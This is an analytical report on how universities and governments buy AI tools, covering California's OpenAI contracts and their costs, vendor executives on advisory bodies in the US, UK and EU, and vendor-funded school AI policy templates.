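The survey did not ask whether people agreed with spending millions on a contract with OpenAI. Clark cited the positive effects as evidence of strong support for AI when he dismissed a petition against the contract, but opponents can cite the scepticism just as easily. Someone who finds ChatGPT useful may still think the free version is enough, and a sceptic may prefer that students use a product with better privacy terms.

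About 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those used the version that Cal State provided, and the vast majority used the free one. Roughly one student in five was therefore using the licensed product. Students had only had access since July, and many already had personal accounts with saved chats, so the share may have risen since the survey. Cal State could check this in its log-in records.

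### The petition and the renewal

In January 2026, faculty opponents delivered a petition urging Cal State to end the contract. By March more than 3,000 people had signed. Over 1,600 of them were Cal State faculty, students and alumni, well under 1% of the Cal State community. The opponents argued that the product was not designed for education and gave unreliable answers. They also objected to its cost while the system faced $144 million in budget cuts and some campuses were closing departments.

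In April 2025 the faculty union also filed a legal charge alleging that the university had refused to negotiate over how the initiative would affect faculty work. California's public employment board issued a complaint against Cal State in January 2026, which moves the case towards a hearing but does not decide it. Settlement talks in March failed.

Cal State renewed in the spring of 2026, before the first contract ran out on 30 June. It will pay $13 million a year for three years and may cancel each year with advance notice, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. Coverage rises from 500,000 to 675,000 people because graduates can now keep their accounts for up to a year. This helps graduates while they look for work and gives OpenAI more time to turn them into paying customers.

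The university's main evidence of support is a vote by its advisory committee on generative AI, which is made up of students, faculty and staff. The committee and its three subcommittees unanimously recommended renewal. The unanimity is surprising because most survey respondents doubted that AI was benefiting education. The members may have answered a narrower question, such as which chatbot to provide if the university was going to provide one. Or the university may have appointed people who already favoured AI. The committee's written recommendation and an account of how its members were chosen would help show which explanation is right.

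California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* lists five reasons for staying with OpenAI: legal and data protection, continuity, price, wider access, and room to explore new uses. The continuity argument is that people already use the tools and a change would mean having to "essentially start from scratch with a new service".

The second reason is a switching cost created by a contract that no other company could bid for. A rival in 2026 had to make up for the trouble of moving everyone, which it would not have had to do in 2025. This is not clear evidence of lock-in, because Cal State also says OpenAI made the cheapest offer by far, so the university might have stayed anyway. Continuity also mattered less than the FAQ suggests if only one student in five was using the licensed version.

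Opposition has continued since the renewal. Students at San Diego State University protested on 20 October 2026 (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*).

### The University of California's deal

The University of California (UC) already had a systemwide contract with OpenAI, dated June 2024, under which campuses could buy ChatGPT licences (University of California, *OpenAI*, 2024). The contract requires UC to issue terms of use to everyone who uses the service. According to Farzan's *CSU went all-in on AI* (2026), each campus decided whether to buy, and as of 18 September 2026 the system still had no single AI product or mandatory AI rules.

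UC's faculty have a formal say in how the university is run. Their Academic Senate sets academic policy, approves courses and decides degree requirements (UCOP, *UC Academic Senate welcomes celebrated scholars and leaders as new chair*, 2026). It advises on other matters. When the chair of a Senate working group on AI submitted its final report in December 2025, he wrote in his covering letter that adapting to AI would require consultation and close collaboration with the administration (UC Academic Senate, 2026).

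In September 2026 administrators told the Regents, UC's governing board, that they wanted AI tools from OpenAI or Anthropic for the whole system. The Korean news article *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026) reports that an update from the president's office promised to consult the Senate before signing a contract. The Academic Council, the Senate's executive body, says it learned of the planned purchase only on 21 October, but a UC spokesperson says administrators had been discussing a partnership with Senate leaders and other faculty since the spring.

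Both accounts could be true if the early conversations were about working with OpenAI in general and the October meeting was the first to cover a specific contract. Dated agendas and emails would show whether that happened.

On 30 October the Council's chair, Susannah Scott, wrote to UC's president, James Milliken, to ask for a delay. She said the Council did not oppose AI, or giving researchers access to it, but was concerned about data privacy, intellectual property and student learning. According to 송, she argued that giving every student a tool that can do much of their coursework could look like approval of AI in every class, which would "sit in tension" with the rules of professors who restrict it. She called it "unwise" to provide universal access before resolving these concerns.

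UC announced the deal on 19 November, three days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents. The Senate learned of the final decision one hour before the public did, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). Scott wrote again the next day, acknowledging that faculty disagreed about the deal's merits but saying, "we are united in our concern about the decision-making process".

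UC gave three reasons for the deal in its news release: more equitable access, stronger data protection and lower costs for campuses. It added in its FAQ that people across the university already use AI and would now do so on terms UC had negotiated. Van Williams, UC's chief information officer, said OpenAI will not use UC's data to improve its technology, which companies often do with data from free chatbots. He also said UC can take legal action if OpenAI causes harm. Milliken told the Senate that every campus chancellor supported the purchase, and that it neither requires anyone to use the tools nor sets academic policy.

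### What each system pays per person

Cal State's contract costs $13 million a year, or about $24 for each of its roughly 533,000 students and staff. The contract can cover 675,000 people, including recent graduates, which would lower the cost to $19 each. The FAQ's price of $1.60 per user must be monthly, because it comes to $19 over a year. The closest rival offered $8 per user per month, or $96 a year.

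UC pays $1.2 million a year to cover more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff, according to *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026). That is about $2 per person per year. The deal excludes UC's hospitals and clinics, so fewer staff may be eligible, but even if it covered only students, the price would be about $4 each.

| Contract | Fee | People covered | Price per person per year |
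|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State, January–June 2025 | $1.9 million for six months | 40,000 | $95 |
| Cal State, July 2025–June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| Cal State, from July 2026 | $13 million a year | 675,000 (533,000 without graduates) | $19 ($24) |
| University of Colorado, from 2026 | $2 million a year | Up to 100,000 | $20 |
| UC, December 2026–December 2027 | $1.2 million | About 565,000 | $2 |

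The University of Colorado's three-year contract, which Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026) reported in February, cost about the same per person as Cal State's renewal, but UC's price was different.

UC appears to have bought less for its money. According to Faisal, the annual fee covers only basic models, and more advanced ones require paid credits, sold at a 20% discount. The fee also covers Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which normally costs $10 per user per month. Cal State's first contract gave unlimited access to what Piedmont Exedra described as a high-powered version. If the renewal does the same, much of the price difference reflects different products. UC would match Cal State's cost per head if its campuses and users spent about $10 million to $13 million a year on credits, so the campuses' spending on credits should count towards the cost of the deal.

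Timing probably explains some of the rest. UC signed about six months after Cal State renewed, while the cost of running AI models was falling quickly. UC's very low entry fee and charges for heavier use also resemble the pay-by-use terms that OpenAI offered US governments in October 2026.

Cal State, a large existing customer, pays OpenAI ten times as much per person as UC does. This could be a sign of lock-in under the switching-cost model, but the two products differ, and UC was also an existing customer, because its campuses had been buying ChatGPT since 2024. A fair test would compare the two contracts line by line, which should be possible because both universities are subject to California's public records law. Cal State can also test its price by asking OpenAI for UC's terms before its first chance to cancel.

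Cal State's price per user has fallen since its first contract, as its spokesperson pointed out, but its annual bill fell only 13%, from $15 million to $13 million. Most of the drop in price per user came from counting 175,000 more people, many of them graduates who may rarely log in.

A price per eligible person also doesn't show how many people use the product. If one in five of the people covered in 2025–26 used their Cal State accounts, the university paid about $150 per user. UC Davis has paid $144 a year for each faculty or staff licence, down from $240, according to its *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. So Cal State's licence for everyone may have cost about as much as separate licences for those who used it. This estimate is rough because it assumes that staff used their accounts as often as students did. One advantage of a licence for everyone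 is that students don't have to apply or prove that they need it.

### Equal access and the complaints about process

One argument for a university licence is equal access, since some students pay for a better chatbot and others can't. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Cal State's Chico campus, told NPR that without a university licence, "You're just systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". Over a quarter of Cal State's undergraduates are the first in their families to go to college, and many students have jobs. The student member of UC's Board of Regents made the same argument.

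How much a licence narrows this gap depends on what it includes and who uses it. Under the UC deal, students who pay for the most advanced models will still have better tools than those who rely on the basic ones, unless their campus buys credits for everyone. At Cal State, most students who used ChatGPT in the first months stayed on the free version, so they got neither the extra features nor the extra privacy. NPR reported that the paid version has features the free one lacks, though Lincoln and Kenney claim its only advantage is that it keeps chats out of OpenAI's training data.

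Equal access also matters more if the tool helps students learn, and the evidence is mixed. 송 mentions a Harvard study in which physics students learned more from an AI tutor than in class, and other studies that found almost no effect. The Harvard tutor was tailored to the course, so the study's results may not apply to a general chatbot.

Critics of the process say that buying the product amounted to an academic decision. Greg Leazer, who teaches information studies at UCLA, called the deal a major new academic policy disguised as procurement. Mulligan and Bamberger made a similar argument about software that scores people. Milliken's answer is correct but incomplete. No rule changed, and professors can still ban AI in their courses, but those who do now have to explain why the university gives it to every student. Brian Dolber, who teaches at Cal State San Marcos, told Mills Rodrigo about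 the same problem, saying "now our bosses are lined up against us too".

Confusion over classroom AI rules can arise without a licence. Cal State's student association complained in February 2026 that some professors encouraged AI while others penalised any use of it, but LAist found similar inconsistency at UC before its deal. Cal State promised clearer guidance when it renewed, more than a year after its first contract. UC's Senate had asked to advise on classroom limits before the rollout, and that advice might have avoided a similar delay.

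UC's strongest reason for not waiting was the price. According to 송, Williams told Scott in October that the negotiations gave UC a chance to cut costs, strengthen protections and extend access to people who could not afford their own licences. Time-limited offers are a common sales technique, and they influence an institution by giving its reviewers less time. OpenAI had just made similar pricing available to governments until the end of 2028, so UC might have got comparable terms a few months later. But Williams knew more about the negotiations than outsiders do, and OpenAI may have set a real deadline, which a written offer with an expiry date would confirm.

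The published evidence supports the complaint about process, even if one accepts the case for equal access. Another term of consultation would have delayed free accounts by a few months, and students could have kept using the tools they had in the meantime. UC administrators had the Council's letter for 20 days before the announcement. But there is no evidence that OpenAI asked them to keep the Senate out.

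Faculty objections can still change terms after a deal is announced, as they did at the University of Colorado. In March 2026, the Boulder campus's provost, Ann Stevens, publicly answered complaints about privacy, corporate influence and shared governance in *Provost Ann Stevens answers questions on CU system-ChatGPT agreement* (Stevens, 2026). By April the university had amended the contract to address one of the faculty's main concerns, according to the minutes of the Boulder Faculty Assembly (2026), though others remained. Three campuses were setting up groups to write guidelines.

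### Using several vendors or building a tool

Neither California deal is exclusive. UCLA gave its students Google's Gemini tools on 23 September 2026, two months before the OpenAI deal, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA expands student AI tool access, prompting responsible use, learning concerns* (2026). Students there can now use both at no charge, which makes it easier for UCLA to drop either one. California's community colleges, a separate system with about 2 million students and faculty, chose Google.

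Other institutions have built their own chat tools on outside developers' models. The University of Michigan released U-M GPT in August 2023, when few companies offered universities a suitable product. Staff and students use the university's own website, and the university can change the models behind it. UC San Diego followed with TritonGPT, which it runs at its supercomputer centre. In Australia, the New South Wales education department began testing its NSWEduChat in public schools in early 2024 and opened it to older students across the state in October 2025. The tool asks students guiding questions instead of writing their essays.

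A tool like this makes it easier to switch models, because saved chats and custom assistants stay with the institution. It also lets educators decide how the chatbot behaves. But the institution still has to pay for models or the computers to run them, and it needs staff to maintain the software. The tool may also lag behind commercial products, and Cal State's survey suggests that students may keep using the chatbot they already know.

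Four days after UC announced its OpenAI deal, LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reported that UC and California's community colleges were discussing expanding their own AI tools to save money and reduce the risks to their data. UC's OpenAI contract runs for one year, so the university could compare the cost of its own tools with OpenAI's renewal price in 2027.

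## Seats on advisory bodies

An advisory body is a committee, board or appointed adviser that recommends decisions to an institution but does not make them. Some of its members may work for companies that the institution buys from or regulates. On Cal State's AI workforce board, for example, technology companies discuss with the university what its graduates should learn, and the university buys from some of those companies. Governments have many similar arrangements.

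### What a seat gives

Members of an advisory body read drafts, hear what worries officials and learn which decisions are coming, so a vendor with a seat may know about a tender months before its rivals do.

Members also influence the agenda. A committee has time for a few topics a year and picks them partly from its members' suggestions. A committee of AI executives will probably spend more time on electricity supply for data centres than on whether a welfare office should use AI at all, even if nobody tries to avoid the second topic.

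Some members of advisory bodies draft the text themselves. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts, many of them from industry, to draft ethical guidelines for AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in 2019 that he and a colleague from an online retailer had drafted a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Metzinger, many industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. His account comes from one disappointed participant, but it describes the draft before and after an objection, which is good evidence that the objection made a difference, the fourth rung of the ladder. The change mattered less in the long run because the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned some of the uses on his list, including certain kinds of social scoring.

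Members and officials also get to know each other, and an official with a technical question may call a member first. These contacts leave almost no record, so outsiders cannot measure them.

A large company can get most of the benefits of an advisory seat without holding one. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him directly. Huang joined the president's science council more than three months later.

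### US rules and the bodies outside them

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups that give collective advice to US agencies. A committee needs a written charter and a federal official who attends its meetings. It must announce meetings in advance, usually hold them in public and release its papers. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and neither the appointing official nor a special interest may influence its advice inappropriately.

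Courts have sometimes enforced these duties. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission met largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, and in 2020 a judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Act. Another judge ruled that year that a presidential commission on policing violated the Act's balance requirement because its members all came from law enforcement. Judges have been more reluctant to find a violation when a committee has some variety in its membership, since the Act does not define a fair balance.

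Officials can often get advice from companies without setting up a committee that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers. The Act does not apply when officials consult people one at a time, or when a group consists only of federal employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that outsiders could attend the meetings of Vice President Cheney's energy task force without becoming members, provided they had no vote or veto. Executives could therefore attend the meetings of a government AI task force and argue for their views without making the Act apply. A separate law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt the department's committees from the Act.

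Conflict-of-interest laws bar federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or their outside employer's. A contract is a particular matter, but a broad policy, such as expanding the use of AI in government, usually is not. The laws do not cover committee members whom an agency appoints as "representatives" to speak for an industry.

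### Executives as advisers and officers

In March 2026 Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can have up to 24. They included Huang, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Michael Dell, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. The member best known for academic research, the physicist John Martinis, had also co-founded a quantum computing company. President Biden's 2021 council had 30 members, 20 of whom belonged to the national academies of science, engineering or medicine. It also included Su and people from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Companies had seats under both presidents, but the 2026 council had few independent scientists to challenge companies' claims about their products.

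The Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power and transport. Of its 22 members, 13 were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

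The framework was voluntary, which suited the developers. But the department had little power to impose binding rules on them, so it might have published something similar without their help. The board's minutes and drafts could show whether the executives weakened particular duties. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted nine months.

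The US Army went further in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They advise part-time on how the Army can use commercial technology, and the Army said it would keep them away from decisions about their own companies.

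Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In August the Army combined its many contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The timing is weak evidence of influence, since officials must have been negotiating the OpenAI contract for some time and Palantir was already a major supplier. It is harder to judge whether an officer's general advice favours one kind of product. An officer who recommends that the Army buy commercial software instead of building its own helps his employer, but a rule about particular contracts does not cover that advice.

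### British advisers and borrowed staff

In Britain one adviser can have as much influence as a committee. In July 2024 the government asked Matt Clifford, co-founder of the technology start-up investor Entrepreneur First, to write a plan for AI. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan* made 50 recommendations in January 2025, and the government said it would take all of them forward. One was to make the UK's rules on text and data mining, which affect what developers may train on, at least as competitive as the EU's. Clifford then advised the prime minister on carrying out the plan until he left that summer.

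AI companies wanted that change, while many musicians, writers and publishers opposed it. The government opened a consultation on the subject a month before the plan came out, but Clifford had already been working on the plan for months, so the published dates do not show who persuaded whom. Ministers later backed away from the proposal after protests, so a role close to the prime minister did not guarantee the result.

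The government had handled an earlier appointment more strictly. When it chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models) or safety tools for them. Jade Leung, who succeeded Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser, worked at OpenAI before joining the government's AI Security Institute. Her time at OpenAI may shape how she sees a problem, but she no longer works there.

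Companies also lend staff or pay for them. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, for a fellowship that places AI engineers in government for a year. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Anthropic engineers work with civil servants on an AI assistant for the government's website. The government gets skills it struggles to recruit, and Anthropic said it wanted officials to be able to maintain the system without the company's help.

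Engineers seconded from AI vendors to government departments have no seat on a committee, but they may choose the model, file formats and tests, which affect how easily the government can switch vendors later. They also learn what a future tender will need. Secondees normally sign confidentiality agreements, which protect documents, but they still leave knowing how the department works. A department could reduce the vendor's advantage by publishing the technical design before it invites bids, or by having its own staff write the tender.

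### The EU's envoy for industrial AI

Under a decision it adopted in 2016, the European Commission should aim for balance in its expert groups, normally choose members through public calls and list them in a public register. According to the Commission's declaration form, experts appointed in a personal capacity must act independently and declare their interests. The new conflict-of-interest policy covers only these experts, and not employees who represent a company, who are meant to speak for it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, found that the reform had made the system more robust and transparent.

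European commissioners personally choose their special advisers, without a public call. The Commission has about 50 of these advisers at a time, and many keep their outside jobs. Each candidate signs a sworn statement and lists their activities, the commissioner's office gives an assurance that there is no conflict of interest, and the personnel department checks the papers. The European Ombudsman inspected the files for 2015 and 2016 and found that the Commission had improved its checks but could not always explain its conclusions. For instance, it could not say whether chairing the supervisory board of a company in the adviser's policy area carried the same risk as being an ordinary member of the board.

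On 3 June 2026, the European Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe its Special Envoy for Industrial AI. Snabe has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering group, since 2018. He will advise President Ursula von der Leyen and the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, and write a report with recommendations. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. The Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* lists data centres, chips, language models, cloud services and the use of AI across industry as parts of his mandate. During his term, he has suspended his seats on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. He kept his position at Siemens.

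Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment: Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026) sets out their case, which rests on four sets of interests:

- **Siemens** sells industrial AI, spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and pressed to narrow the AI Act.
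- **Google Cloud and C3.ai** remain a concern despite the suspensions, because Snabe still holds C3.ai stock worth more than $4 million.
- **Bloom Energy**, where he is a director and holds securities, sells on-site power generation for data centres.
- **Temasek**, a Singaporean investment company where he is also a director, owns stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba.

The four links are not equally strong. The Commission distinguishes outside jobs that have a "theoretical link" to an adviser's mandate from those that have a "specific" one. In its example, a board member of a food company may advise on simplifying tax rules in general but not on the VAT rate for food. Temasek invests in so many industries that its link to the mandate is closer to theoretical. Siemens and Bloom Energy sell products that the mandate expressly covers, and higher spending on industrial AI could raise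 the value of Snabe's C3.ai shares whether or not he attends its board meetings.

The Commission defends Snabe's appointment on the grounds that it assessed his interests beforehand and found no conflict. It also said it needed expertise that its own staff did not have to the same extent. *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (Cuomo, 2026) reports that a spokesman promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but cited data protection when journalists asked for details. The spokesman also said that Snabe would work only on innovation and have no part in legislation or regulation. The press release suggests a wider role, since Snabe is to help ensure "coherence" between technological innovation and the EU's laws.

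Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the mandate, the selection procedure and the conflict-of-interest assessment. In 2015 the Ombudsman had faulted the Commission for how it handled a similar complaint about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). In August the Commission replied that it could not release the assessment documents for privacy reasons (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*).

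The campaign groups got no reply to their letter. On 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). That inquiry covered only the failure to reply. A further case, which the Ombudsman published on 12 November, concerns the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists the issues as a failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest and a failure to be open about decisions.

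The case is at an early stage. The Ombudsman cannot cancel the appointment, and her conclusions do not bind the Commission, but she can inspect files that the public cannot see. The dates in those files would matter, because her predecessor found that commissioners' offices had sometimes signed the assurance on the same day as the candidate's list of activities. The Commission replied that the offices had been in contact with candidates well before the papers arrived and already knew what they needed to know.

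The public record shows that Snabe's companies have access, through him, to the people who decide EU policy on industrial AI, but not yet that he has changed anything. Once his report is published, readers can test this better by comparing its recommendations with the positions Siemens took before June 2026. If they agree, the Commission will need to show what other evidence he used.

### What votes on new drugs reveal

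Few advisory bodies on AI take recorded votes, so researchers cannot easily compare members with vendor ties to those without. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and records both the votes and the members' financial interests. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) uses these records to analyse 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

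She reported her results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that members with a tie were as likely to favour the company applying for approval as members with no ties. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a probability, assuming that a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for the company.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a vote for the company |
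|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the company | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Post on an advisory board, only for the company | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

Members tied only to the company favoured it more often, and those who sat on its advisory board did so by far the most. The advisory board estimate is imprecise, since the reported p-value implies that the true ratio could plausibly range from about 1.6 to 15. Members with ties to several companies did not differ measurably from members without ties, but the results don't rule out a moderate effect.

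The votes do not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Companies look for advisers who already think well of their products, and an expert who has worked on a drug may know more about its benefits. In a 2006 study of 221 FDA meetings held from 2001 to 2004, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that leaving out members with conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drug at most meetings but would not have changed which side had the majority.

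The comparison with AI councils is loose. FDA committee members answer narrow questions about one product, after reading trial data and hearing the agency's own reviewers. An AI council gives broad advice, often without independent data, so a member's interests have more room to influence it. Most of the FDA members were also doctors and researchers with side income from industry, whereas Huang and Zuckerberg run the companies concerned. Members' interests could well have a larger effect on AI councils, but nobody has measured it.

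### University leaders on vendors' boards

Vendors can also gain influence through advisory boards they set up. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a higher education advisory board led by Rick Levin, a former president of Yale and former head of the online course company Coursera. Its other members included David Leebron, a former president of Rice University, and staff responsible for digital learning at Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas at Austin. The company gets advice on what universities need and an association with well-known names. The members can press for better privacy terms or for features that support learning, and they hear about products early.

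Pham-Kanter's largest effect involved posts of this type. That finding should be applied here with caution, because a university official does not vote on a drug, and no record shows that any member of Anthropic's board influenced a purchase. The first thing to check is whether a member also helps decide which AI products their university buys. Former presidents usually do not. A serving official may write the requirements or informally advise the purchasing office.

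US universities have faced this problem before, with student lenders. In 2007 New York's attorney general found that financial aid officials at several universities owned stock in a student loan company that their offices recommended to students. Some lenders also paid aid officials to sit on their advisory boards. In 2008 Congress barred financial aid staff from accepting anything of value, apart from reasonable expenses, for serving on a lender's advisory board, though they could still give advice. No similar federal law covers university officials who advise AI companies, although state ethics laws and the universities' own policies may.

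### What the remedies can do

The argument for industry seats is that they bring in expertise officials lack, and strict rules on conflicts of interest can make that expertise harder to get. In 2007 Congress limited how many FDA advisers with conflicts could receive waivers, then removed the limit in 2012, partly because the agency was struggling to fill its committees. Finding advisers without conflicts is probably harder in AI, because so many leading researchers work for a few companies.

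Governments rely most on disclosure, and the evidence for it is mixed. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in an experiment published in 2005. Students guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who could see it better. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those secretly paid for high guesses suggested about $20, and those who had to disclose that incentive suggested about $24. The students discounted the advice too little, so disclosure left them worse off. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

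In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest refused it more often if they would have to disclose it. Publishing interests may therefore do more good before an appointment, while the candidate can still sell shares or leave a board. The Commission prevents even that effect by refusing to publish its assessment of Snabe, though The Good Lobby could find his C3.ai shares because US law requires directors to report them.

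Recusal, or stepping out of decisions that affect one's interests, works well for a contract or a single drug, where the affected decision is easy to identify. It works poorly for a broad mandate: if Snabe stepped out of every discussion that affected Siemens, he could hardly advise on industrial AI at all. After the 2016 inquiry, the Ombudsman advised the Commission to define mandates as specifically as possible, partly so that it could identify overlaps with members' interests in advance.

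Only indirect evidence supports balancing the membership of advisory bodies. Pham-Kanter's result for members with several ties gives some support to seating rival companies together, since a member with links to competitors has less reason to favour one of them. But AI vendors also share interests. Nvidia, Meta and Oracle would all gain from more public spending on AI, and adding a fourth vendor would not produce an argument against it. A committee needs members who would lose from the industry's preferred policy, such as taxpayers' groups or staff who would have to use the tools, and those members need enough technical support to contest the industry's claims.

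Some governments take advice from industry while limiting its role. By law, FDA drug committees include an industry representative who can join discussions but cannot vote. In April 2025 the agency said it would stop appointing employees of the companies it regulates to its advisory committees, except where the law requires it. The EU's AI Act creates an advisory forum that includes companies and civil society, and a separate scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI providers. Officials can ask the forum what a rule would cost and ask the panel to check the answer.

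No study has yet compared the advice these two kinds of body give on the same question. The EU could make such a study possible at little cost by sending both bodies the same drafts and publishing their dated comments.

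## Template policies, guidance and training supplied by vendors

A template policy is a ready-made policy, guideline or clause that an institution can adopt with little change, instead of writing its own from an advisory body's recommendations. Vendors write some templates, help pay for others and train many of the people who apply them.

### Why institutions adopt ready-made text

Few schools or small towns employ anyone to write rules about AI. Gallup polls in 2026 found that 59% of American school educators used AI for work, but only 18% had received formal guidance from administrators. To write a policy, a principal may need to read the privacy laws, find out what each product does with student data, consult teachers and pay a lawyer to check the draft. A principal who needs a policy by next month can instead download a template and insert the school's name in an afternoon.

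A policy template downloaded from a vendor may well be better than what the school could write itself. It is also safer for the principal, because a rule that fifty other districts use is easier to defend when something goes wrong. Each change takes time and makes the principal responsible for the new wording, so most clauses stay in, including those nobody discussed.

Clauses also tend to stay in a policy once it is in force. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined AI guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Only 47% of the documents committed the state to regular reviews, and 72% had no version history.

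Software settings persist for the same reason. Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that read licence plates and a network for sharing the results. In a letter to its city council, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) noted that Flock's data-sharing settings had stayed on for more than a year in Mountain View, another Californian city.

Vendors write or fund policy templates, and buyers share their own. A vendor's terms of use can also become an institution's policy when a contract refers to them.

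### The TeachAI toolkit

TeachAI advises schools and education ministries on AI. Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, launched it in May 2023 with partners including Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. GeekWire reported at the time that the initiative would bring together technology leaders from companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco and OpenAI.

TeachAI's donors have included Microsoft, the Adobe Foundation and the Gates Foundation. In a progress report, TeachAI (2024) thanked its donors for "expert insights" given through its advisory committee and working groups. The committee has over 100 member organisations, which see resources early and comment on them. TeachAI lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as members, along with both national teachers' unions and Deb Raji, a researcher known for exposing flaws in AI systems. Forty-four state education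 agencies also take part in the initiative.

TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (Yongpradit, Vachatimanont and colleagues, 2023), published in October 2023, lists authors who worked mainly for non-profits and education groups, none of them for a company that sells AI models. "Leading tech organizations" gave input and reviewed the text, according to TeachAI's *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit* (2023).

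The toolkit's central document is TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, which a school system can download and adapt. Its first principle is "We use AI to help all of our students achieve their educational goals". A school that adopts this sentence has decided to use AI before discussing what to use it for. The school also promises to "make AI resources universally accessible" and, even in the section on cheating, to "use AI to advance the fundamental values of academic integrity". But schools also agree to evaluate "if and when to use AI tools", and TeachAI warns that the sample is not a definitive model.

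The sample guidance also restricts AI in ways that vendors might not like. Teachers may not leave grading entirely to AI, and schools may not use it to monitor teachers in the classroom. Another clause bans software that claims to detect AI-written work, "as their accuracy is questionable". The ban suits companies that make chatbots, but the concern about accuracy is sound, since detectors have led to false accusations of cheating against students. The fact that a clause serves a donor's interest is therefore weak evidence that the donor asked for it.

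The main omission from the sample guidance is procurement. Schools must check tools for privacy, bias and compliance with the law, but the guidance does not cover what to ask a vendor about price, test results or leaving the contract. It sets no minimum age and requires no evidence that a product helps students learn. Its only help with buying AI is five links, one of them to principles from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members sell education technology.

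TeachAI has clearly influenced states. Memon and colleagues found that 28 of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, as many as cited the US Department of Education. Wyoming used its template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The National School Boards Association (NSBA) also recommended the toolkit to its members. Of the 22 documents that credit anyone, 21 cite a non-profit, but only seven list one as a contributor, and none lists a parent.

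Many states wrote their own procurement guidance. About 83% of the documents include advice on evaluating vendors. Rhode Island tells schools to put a maximum price in their contracts, and Montana, Michigan and North Carolina provide scoring sheets for comparing products.

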